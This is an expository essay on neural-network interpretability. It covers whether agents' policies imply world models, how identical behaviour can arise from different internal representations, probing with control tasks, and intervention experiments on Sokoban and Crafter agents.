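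Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less information than this. Suppose two variables always change at the same moment, such as a lamp's brightness and the reading on a light meter. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp affects the meter or the meter affects the lamp, so, as Richens and colleagues observe, an agent could achieve every goal in that environment without any information about which is the cause. It would need that information only if someone changed one of them from outside, for instance by holding the meter's needle still.

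Behaviour in one environment may not predict behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. Treatment 0 gives a good result for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models can agree about everything the AI has encountered so far but differ about these new patients. In one, treatment 0 works for 20% of them and treatment 1 for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

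Bellot and colleagues showed that behaviour in such cases sometimes rules out certain decisions, and that it rules out more if we have observed the agent in several environments. But if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, without learning how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

### From transition probabilities to concepts

Richens and colleagues claim only that a competent agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose engineers worked out the right first action for every possible goal and stored the answers in a table. A robot that looked up its first action in the table would pass every test, and the procedure would recover the gripper's 0.3, even though no entry contains that number and the robot never calculates with it.

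A table covering every combination of sequences for goals with 50 attempts would be far too big to build. A real neural network that performed as well would probably have to work out its answers from more compact information, perhaps something like a world model. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the network's size as well as its behaviour. To find out whether the network acts on that information, researchers have to intervene on its internal states.

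The commentary on Richens and Everitt's paper makes a related objection to the term "world model". The researcher chooses the variables in the recovered model, so she could question the same agent about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about dietary habits and life expectancy, and get two different causal models. Each would describe what the agent's choices imply about its own set of variables, but neither need match the concepts the agent itself uses. Levine raises the same question and mentions work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on when two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other.

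The researcher also chooses the states in the 2025 theorem. Suppose she describes the sorting robot's trays only in terms of red and blue pieces, and every red piece is a cube. The procedure will give her probabilities for red pieces, but it would give the same numbers if she had written "cube" instead of "red". Adding states with red balls and blue cubes would help. If the robot is competent at goals that involve all of these pieces, and colour and shape affect what happens to them in different ways, its policy must be sensitive to both.

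Even then, the researcher gets a separate probability for each state, action and outcome. A robot that had grouped the red pieces together and learned one fact about all of them could produce the same list of probabilities as a robot that had learned about each piece individually. If someone put a red cone on the tray, only the first robot could apply what it had learned about red things. But the cone isn't among the researcher's states, so none of her goals involve it, and a robot's competence at those goals doesn't show whether it grouped the red pieces.

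## Can the same behaviour come from different internal representations?

In 1956 Edward Moore published theorems about how much an experimenter can learn about a simple machine's internal workings just by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs.

### Moore's machines

A Moore machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and each input moves it to its next state. An agent with finitely many internal states is a Moore machine if it chooses actions based on its internal state and updates that state after each observation.

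Take a lamp with one button, which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp could contain a machine with two states, or one with four states that follow each other in a cycle:

| State | Lamp | State after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | 1 |
| 1 | On | 2 |
| 2 | Off | 3 |
| 3 | On | 0 |

The lamp behaves the same way with either machine, however many times someone presses the button. Moore showed that experiments of this sort can't distinguish between behaviourally equivalent machines, which give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. An experimenter could work out the smallest machine that behaves like the lamp, but not whether the lamp contains that machine or a bigger one. The four-state machine encodes whether the number of presses is a multiple of four, but this information never affects the light.

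Real experiments also have to end. A lamp that fails at the thousandth press will pass the first 999 tests. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a longer test. A known limit on the number of states can rule such machines out, because a lamp that fails at the thousandth press needs enough states to track the number of presses. But a neural network has so many possible states that such a limit is little help.

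Behaviour reveals more to someone who already has the machine's full diagram. Moore proved that if no two states in the diagram are equivalent, there is always an experiment whose outputs show which state the machine is in when the experiment ends.

### The same outputs from different weights

A neural network can also change on the inside without any change in its outputs, and in the simplest networks we can see exactly how. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W₁ to get an internal state h, then multiplies h by another grid W₂ to get the output y:

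h = W₁x

y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Now choose any square matrix Q that has an inverse, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The internal state becomes Qh, but the output is

y = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. This is true for every possible input, including inputs that the network has never received.

We can try this on a tiny version of the sorting robot. Its input is (1, 0) for a red cube and (0, 1) for a blue ball, and its two outputs are the signals for bin A and bin B. In what we can call the plain network, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, which passes numbers on unchanged. The mixed network comes from the plain one by using

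Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and Q⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row.

| Piece | Plain: internal state | Plain: output | Mixed: internal state | Mixed: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue ball | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both networks put the cube in bin A and the ball in bin B. To compare the networks internally, we can take the dot product of the cube's and ball's states in each one, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the plain network this gives 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, so the two states are at right angles. In the mixed network it gives 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

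An engineer who recorded the first unit of the plain network would find it active only for cubes, and might label it "cube". In the mixed network, the same unit is active for both pieces. A probe that relied on this unit would work on the plain network but misclassify every ball as a cube in the mixed one. However, an engineer could easily fit a new probe to the mixed network, because Q is invertible and so loses no information. Both networks encode which piece is on the tray and use that information to choose a bin, but they encode it in different formats.

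### Comparing internal states

Units in different networks don't come in any standard order, and one network may have more of them than another. Researchers therefore often compare networks by how each one arranges a set of inputs. If H is a grid with one column for each input's internal state, the representational similarity matrix is

RSM = HᵀH

Each entry in a network's matrix is the dot product of the network's internal states for two inputs. The plain network's matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the mixed network's is [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. Neuroscientists make similar matrices from recordings of brain activity, which lets them compare a brain with a network.

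The matrix stays the same if all the internal states rotate together, but it usually changes if they stretch or lean, as they do under the Q in the example. Researchers disagree about whether such a change should count as a difference. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, report that some want to ignore every change that a following linear layer could undo. By that standard, the plain and mixed networks are the same. Others object that this standard treats nearly all sets of internal states as equivalent when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, and that such changes affect how a network learns. A claim that two networks "represent things differently" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which differences count.

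### A network with an elephant inside

The Q transformation produces many networks from one, but not all the networks that can do a given task. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set for two-layer linear networks. They assumed only that the internal layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. Their results don't depend on the training data or on how a network arrived at its weights.

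A training set divides the possible input signals into those that matter for the task, those that occur but are irrelevant, and those that never occur. The weights can transform irrelevant signals in many ways, as long as the effects cancel out before the output. Braun and colleagues classify the networks with the lowest possible training error by what else they minimise, such as the size of a matrix, measured as the sum of its squared entries.

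| Class | What the network also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares solution | Size of W₂W₁, the overall map from input to output | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | Size of the internal states on the training inputs, plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

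The classes overlap. The plain network belongs to all four, while the mixed network is only a general and a least-squares solution.

Braun and colleagues call representations task-specific when the training data fix the similarity matrix, and task-agnostic when the matrix depends on the network's particular weights. Least-squares solutions can be task-agnostic because they keep the overall map small without restricting how it is split between the two layers. In the two minimum-norm classes, the internal states can differ only by a rotation or reflection applied to all of them together, which doesn't change their dot products.

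Braun and colleagues built a network whose internal activity looked like a picture of an elephant, to show how much freedom the task-agnostic classes allow. The task was to place 16 items in a hierarchy. Each item was a list of 16 random numbers, and the correct output was a list of 31 ones and zeros. For a pea, the output had ones for categories such as "alive", "plant" and "vegetable" and zeros for categories such as "animal" and "bird". The network had 16 internal units, so its activity for all 16 items formed a 16 by 16 grid. Braun and colleagues chose starting weights that would make this grid look like the elephant, then trained the network until its outputs were right.

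The same behaviour can come from different internal representations because random inputs can be mapped to almost any set of internal states. As long as no item's state is a combination of the other items' states, there is a second layer that maps each state to the correct answer. The elephant network's similarity matrix is highly structured, but that structure comes from the picture and is unrelated to peas or birds.

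In the minimum representation-norm network, the raw activity looks like noise, so someone inspecting individual units could miss the hierarchy. The similarity matrix does show the hierarchy, with higher values for items that are closer together in it. The minimum weight-norm network's matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the random input lists.

### The same internal states with different outputs

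The same internal representations can also produce different behaviour. If we swap the two rows of W₂ in the plain network, its behaviour reverses and it puts cubes in bin B and balls in bin A, though its internal states are unchanged.

This is a problem for researchers who use internal similarity as evidence that two systems work alike. Braun and colleagues tested two common methods on small networks that moved between different solutions to a task. For the least-squares class, for example, they repeatedly disturbed the weights at random, then corrected them until the network performed its task perfectly again. They compared networks that did the same task, and also networks that did different tasks.

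One method uses linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's. The score depended mainly on which classes the networks belonged to, and only slightly on whether they did the same task. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks' activity well because they also carried information their own task didn't need. The other method compares similarity matrices. When at least one network was task-agnostic, the score varied unpredictably as the weights drifted. The score stayed constant between task-specific networks, but it was imperfect between a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network even when they did the same task.

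Braun and colleagues also fitted a separate readout to a network's internal states at the start of its walk. The readout's errors soon grew because it stayed fixed while the internal states changed. The network's own outputs on the training inputs stayed the same because its second layer changed along with the internal states. Neuroscientists have recorded a similar drift in several species, where the brain activity that goes with a stimulus changes over time. The simulation shows that such drift doesn't have to mean any change in what the animal perceives or does.

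Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, seem to contradict this, since they prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. But they define both terms differently. Let X be the input and let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' internal states. Almudévar and Ortega call the networks representationally similar if

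I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

which means that someone who has either internal state would learn nothing more about the input from the other. Functional similarity is the same condition with the correct answer Y in place of X. If two internal states contain the same information about the input, they must also contain the same information about anything that can be worked out from the input, so the proof is short.

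These definitions don't refer to the networks' outputs. The table shows how three changes to the plain network affect each measure. The last change adds a unit to the robot's network that encodes the piece's position on the tray but has no connection to the outputs.

| Change | Outputs | Similarity matrix | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply Q and Q⁻¹ | Same | Different | Same |
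| Swap the bins in W₂ | Different | Same | Same |
| Add an unconnected position unit | Same | Different | Different |

Braun and colleagues compare outputs with similarity matrices, holding each network's second layer fixed. Almudévar and Ortega compare information and allow for fitting the best possible new readout. A robot with swapped bins is functionally similar to the original in their sense, because a new second layer could make either robot sort correctly. So the two results are compatible. To predict where a robot will put a cube, we need Braun and colleagues' sense of function, because the robot acts through its existing second layer. Almudévar and Ortega's sense is more useful to an engineer who plans to retrain that layer.

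Almudévar and Ortega agree that the implication holds in only one direction. The robot with the position unit contains the same information as the plain robot about which bin is correct, but more about the tray. Coarser tasks leave more room for such differences. Networks that contain the same information about 100 kinds of object must contain the same information about 20 broader groups of them, but the reverse needn't be true.

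In practice, researchers can't fit a perfect readout, so Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version of their result for limited readouts. They test it by stitching, in which a small translator layer connects the early part of one network to the later part of another. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition networks. When a translator could reconstruct each layer's activity almost perfectly from the other's, the stitched networks almost always kept over 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs also kept over 95% with much lower reconstruction scores.

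Scores also rose when the translator could do more than rotate and rescale the activity. Similarly, the plain and mixed networks match if we allow any linear translation, but not if we allow only rotation. The experiments covered only image classifiers, compared only networks of the same broad type, and included no transformers, so they are limited evidence about robot policies.

### What noise does to the options

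Many different internal states can produce the same outputs, so it is surprising that real networks and brains often have internal states that reflect the structure of their tasks. The need to handle new or noisy inputs may not explain this, because Braun and colleagues prove that two-layer linear networks can handle both without task-specific representations.

In the robot example, noise ξ in the camera signal shifts the output by W₂W₁ξ. The plain and mixed networks have the same W₂W₁, so noise causes the same errors in both. Tolerance of input noise favours a small W₂W₁, because a network that responds to signals that never occur in training will also respond to noise that resembles them. Selecting for noise tolerance therefore selects the least-squares class, which includes task-agnostic networks. The plain and mixed networks also generalise equally well, because they give the same answers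 to every new input.

Noise in the weights is different, because it affects each layer separately. With a convenient choice of noise levels, Braun and colleagues find that the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs, ‖·‖² is the size of a matrix as defined above, and c doesn't depend on which solution the network uses. In the plain network, both sizes are 2, for a total of 4. In the mixed network, both are 3, for a total of 6. If every weight has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error works out at about 0.040 per piece for the plain network and 0.060 for the mixed one. When the mixed network receives a ball, its second layer has to subtract one unit's activity from the other's to get zero for bin A, and any error in the weights spoils the cancellation.

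We can also see why the best networks must share a similarity matrix. Any Q for the robot stretches the internal states by a factor s₁ in one direction and s₂ in another at right angles to it, apart from any rotation or reflection. Q⁻¹ has to reverse this, so the total is

s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₁² + 1/s₂²

Each pair s² + 1/s² is at least 2, and equals 2 only when s is 1. The total therefore reaches its minimum of 4 only if Q doesn't stretch anything. Q must then be a rotation or reflection, which leaves every dot product unchanged. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that only minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error under noise in the weights.

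Their theorem describes the best networks, and networks that are nearly as good can be under little pressure to match them. If the top right entry of Q were 0.1 instead of 1, the dot product between cube and ball would be 0.1 and the total would be 4.02, only half a percent above the minimum.

The connections between neurons in a brain fluctuate, so brains may be under this kind of pressure. A trained robot's weights usually stay fixed, but a penalty on large weights during training has a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may help explain why separate systems develop similar representations, though they call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle. An engineer who knows that a network was trained under such a penalty has some reason to expect its internal states to reflect the task, but that reason comes from knowing how the network was trained,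 not from observing its behaviour.

### Networks that aren't linear

Most networks in use apply a nonlinear step to each unit's activity. The commonest is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An arbitrary Q no longer works, because the second layer can't undo a change once ReLU has discarded the negative values. No one has a full description of the solutions for such networks in general, but Braun and colleagues used several changes that leave the outputs alone:

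- multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number
- duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies
- add units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- change weights that only affect signals absent from the training data, such as those from pixels that are always blank.

Units with outgoing weights of zero are a pure case of information that a network encodes but doesn't use.

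Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 internal units to recognise handwritten digits. They altered one network's weights until its activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while it still gave every training image the same label as before. This is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs identical, because the network's confidence in each label could change, as could its answers to new images. But the changes in the list above, which preserve the outputs on the training data exactly, also produced a task-agnostic similarity matrix.

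Noise affected these networks much as it affected linear ones. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights for absent signals. Noise in the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless units more than the originals, although it harmed those with duplicated units less because the errors in the two copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all the versions were equally accurate on new digits. These experiments tested only a few specific changes, so they support the linear theory but don't extend its proof.

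### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues built their strange networks on purpose, so their work leaves open whether ordinary training produces anything like them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that acquired the same behaviour in two ways.

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each generate a single image. A network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Running the network on every point in a grid produces the image. The image shows the network's complete behaviour on that grid, because no input is left untested. Kumar and colleagues could also draw the activity of each internal unit as an image, and see how the picture forms from layer to layer.

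One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation made by randomly altering the parents' networks. Users could follow whatever interested them and continue from images that others had published. One lineage led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, until it produced an effectively identical skull.

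The skull is nearly symmetrical, and in the Picbreeder network this left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A unit can create symmetry by computing a function that has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, and anything computed from that unit alone is also symmetrical. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final output.

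Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network's representation as fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one shared piece could do, such as drawing both sides of the face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. The researchers compare this representation to code full of copied and slightly altered passages.

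They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained skull, changing a single weight produced meaningless distortions and almost always broke the symmetry. They found similar contrasts for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple only swung the stem, while weights in the trained apple often changed the stem, the body and the colour together.

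Kumar and colleagues printed sweeps chosen to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also released the full set. They found the same disorder in networks with only ReLU units, so an unusual mixture of unit types didn't cause it. The disorder also remained when they looked at combinations of units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These tests were a check for an orderly representation spread across many units of the trained network, in the way that the mixed network spreads "ball" across two.

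This difference is more serious than the one between the plain and mixed robots, which had the same information in different formats. If using the concept of symmetry means treating matching points on the left and right alike and building on the match, the evidence supports the claim that the Picbreeder network uses it and counts against the same claim for the trained network. An observer who saw only the two skulls might say that both networks use the concept, because the pictures don't reveal this difference.

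The comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference, because the two routes differed in their algorithm, whether the network grew from a smaller one, the order in which features appeared, and whether there was a target. In the skull's ancestry, for example, symmetry arose long before anything that looked like a face. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a target matters more than the choice of algorithm, though size is only indirect evidence of disorder.

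Random changes to the weights may also have contributed. Picbreeder users saw a network's offspring only after such changes, so networks whose pictures changed in sensible ways probably left more descendants. This selection would be a little like the pressure from noisy weights in Braun and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem doesn't cover networks like these.

### From skulls to large models

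Kumar and colleagues compare large language models to the skull picture. Each point in the picture corresponds to a prompt, and the whole picture corresponds to all the answers the model would give. They suggest that a model could give excellent answers to a huge range of prompts and still have fractured internal representations, and that this fracturing might make it worse at learning new things or at handling subjects with little training data.

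The skull example shows that a network can produce perfect outputs from disorderly internal representations. It doesn't show that large models do this. The networks in the comparison are tiny, and each learned a single image. Large models learn from vast numbers of examples, and a network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better with one shared mechanism for symmetry than with thousands of separate ones. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but don't settle it. Their evidence that disorder would hinder learning also comes mostly from varying the networks' weights, not from teaching the two kinds of network new pictures.

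For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely on behaviour and on other researchers' studies. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave a total of ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects. It could also have used a single procedure that received the wrong numbers when the objects were animals. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with words in a sentence. But the word task may just be harder, because the words also have to make grammatical sense together.

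These models are now old, and GPT-4 already got the chickens right. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, its success doesn't settle the matter either, because it might have one procedure for adding things up or many separate ones that all work. Studies of models' internals are better evidence, and Kumar and colleagues cite several that found collections of narrow rules. In one, a version of the language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total. These findings concern particular tasks in particular models, and an estimate can be a sensible part of a single general method.

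To test whether a model uses the same procedure to add pencils and chickens, a researcher could alter the internal states that seem to carry the running total for pencils. If the corresponding alteration changed the total for chickens in the same way, that would be good evidence that the model uses one procedure for both.

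## How can one tell whether an encoded concept controls action?

Altering a language model's running total to see whether its answer changes is one case of a general procedure for finding out whether an agent uses a concept:

1. Choose a candidate concept, and write down what an agent that used it would do in cases where rival rules predict something else.
2. Train a probe to predict the concept from the agent's internal states.
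3. Compare the probe with control probes, which show how well it could do without the concept.
4. Change the encoded value and leave everything else as it was.
5. Check whether the agent's behaviour changes in the predicted way, and whether an arbitrary change of the same size has the same effect.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a learner. If a network's internal states preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn to predict any property of the input from those states. The probe's accuracy may then reflect its abilities more than anything the network has done.

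Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from that list. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo had no way to learn these arbitrary tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

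selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises random labels very well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Its low selectivity shows that it would probably have done well whether or not the network encoded the information, but not that the information is missing.

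Controls can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. More recent researchers have designed controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States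 from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

Probing the sorting robot requires the same kind of control. An engineer who suspects that her colour probe is detecting the slot can shuffle the colour labels among pieces in the same slot and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. If the original probe does no better than the second, it has detected nothing about colour that could not be inferred from the slot.

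*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the property being probed. But a selective probe for "red" may be detecting shape if it was trained on the robot's original trays, and even a probe that does detect red can't show that the network uses that information to choose its actions.

### A search for plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

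The agent is a DRC, a type introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the consequences of actions. DRC agents nevertheless play Sokoban very well, and solve more levels if they have to wait before moving. They might be planning, or they might have learned complicated rules of thumb that work better with more computation. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

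They looked for two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers had to let the agent finish a level before they could label its squares.

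The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square on the board. The researchers could therefore guess where information about a square would be, which made the search much easier than in most networks. Their basic probe takes the 32 numbers for one square and predicts that square's label. It has only 160 weights, which leaves little room for memorising. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on another 1,000.

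Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which scores each label separately and averages the scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect probe scores 1. As a baseline, they trained probes on each square's raw contents.

| Concept | Raw square | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
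|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Box push direction | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

This baseline is easy to beat because the raw contents of one square contain no information about the rest of the board, whereas the network could have brought information from elsewhere to that square. Baseline probes that could also see the eight neighbouring squares scored 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the probes on the network. An untrained network of the same design would have been a better control. But Bush and colleagues also probed the agent every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training, and the scores rose, mostly early on, which the network's design alone can't explain.

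### How the plans form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form routes from boxes to targets. The network runs three rounds of computation before each move, and the routes changed from round to round. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a planning method that works from both ends of a problem towards the middle.

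The decoded routes also changed when following them would have failed. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. A few rounds later, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the agent found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in some levels but not others.

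These are selected examples, mostly from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. They show what the decoded plans can look like, but not how often the agent revises a bad one. They also don't establish that the agent acts on the plans. If an agent had fixed habits, a probe might predict its future without finding anything that guides its next move.

### Rewriting a plan

To test whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. Training a linear probe produces a list of 32 weights for each label. If **g** is the network's list of numbers for a square and **w** is the list of weights for "left", then

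**g**′ = **g** + **w**

moves the network's state towards the one that normally goes with "left".

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had moved past it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of weights of a similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across five probes.

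| Intervention | Layer | Trained probe | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6 (± 0.5) | 33.7 (± 32.7) |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1 (± 1.9) | 29.8 (± 36.8) |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8 (± 0.0) | 27.8 (± 37.9) |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2 (± 1.4) | 31.5 (± 13.9) |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7 (± 1.1) | 30.9 (± 25.8) |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6 (± 2.4) | 4.1 (± 5.4) |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the encoded directions. The researchers had specified the new behaviour in advance, and an intervention that only disrupted the agent would rarely have made it solve the level that way. The agent also completed the long route even though the added direction covered only its first square. In the examples Bush and colleagues published, the decoded plan changed to the long route too.

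However, the random weights worked surprisingly often. Some random lists succeeded in many levels and others in very few, as the large standard deviations show, and five lists are too few to estimate the average well. The contrast is clearest for the box's route in layer 3 and weakest for the same route in layer 1.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" labels, the interventions worked less well, especially those on the agent's own path. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies less on this when it chooses a route for a box.

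### Extra time to think

If the agent plans by searching, extra computation should improve its plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 rounds of computation before it could act. Over those rounds, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of the agent's later actions.

They then built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box and target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto the nearer target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. A backward search from the far end takes longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor, so an agent that plans this way should need more time to avoid the mistake. As predicted, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps to do so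 when it had length 14.

In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. The researchers then removed the extra time and wrote part of the missing plan into the network. In one version, they added the direction the agent had to step to enter the corridor. In another, they added a direction that would move the nearer box out of the way. With these additions, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed.

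In layer 2, adding the agent's step was highly successful, but adding the box's direction did no better than random weights. In layer 3, adding the box's direction worked much better. Bush and colleagues think the network may detect conflicts between plans in layer 2 or just after it, and can still change the boxes' routes in layer 3.

The researchers also compared the 50 versions of the agent saved during training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from extra time. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments in which writing a plan into the agent replaced the extra time.

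Most of the evidence comes from one agent and one puzzle. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in DRC agents of other sizes and in a different kind of network, and got preliminary probing results from a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in environments less like a grid.

### Changing the game in Crafter

A researcher can also change the situation instead of the network. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or eating a plant, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls.

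During training, a part of the system called the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state of the game:

V(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ, set to 0.99 here, makes later rewards count slightly less. Naderi and colleagues changed one or two features of a game state, such as whether the agent had a pickaxe, and recorded how V changed. For each change, they used the rules of the game to predict which state should have the highest value.

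| Test | Prediction | Cases | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest with a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in the inventory | 3,483 | 95.61 |
| Iron | Highest with iron in view and a stone pickaxe in the inventory | 6,567 | 87.67 |
| Plant | Higher for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31 |
| Inventory | Lower with a late-game inventory, in both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.1 |

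A critic that ranked the states at random would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time. The inventory result is less obvious. This agent has no memory, so the critic can't count past achievements, but the items the agent carries roughly indicate how many achievements remain.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned when a diamond can be collected, and has not just associated diamonds with reward. Their diamond test can't quite establish this. Suppose a critic added 1 for any diamond and 1 for any iron pickaxe, without connecting the two. It would value the four combinations at 2, 1, 1 and 0, and would pass. A better test would check whether a pickaxe adds more value when there is a diamond:

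V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(diamond, no pickaxe) > V(no diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe)

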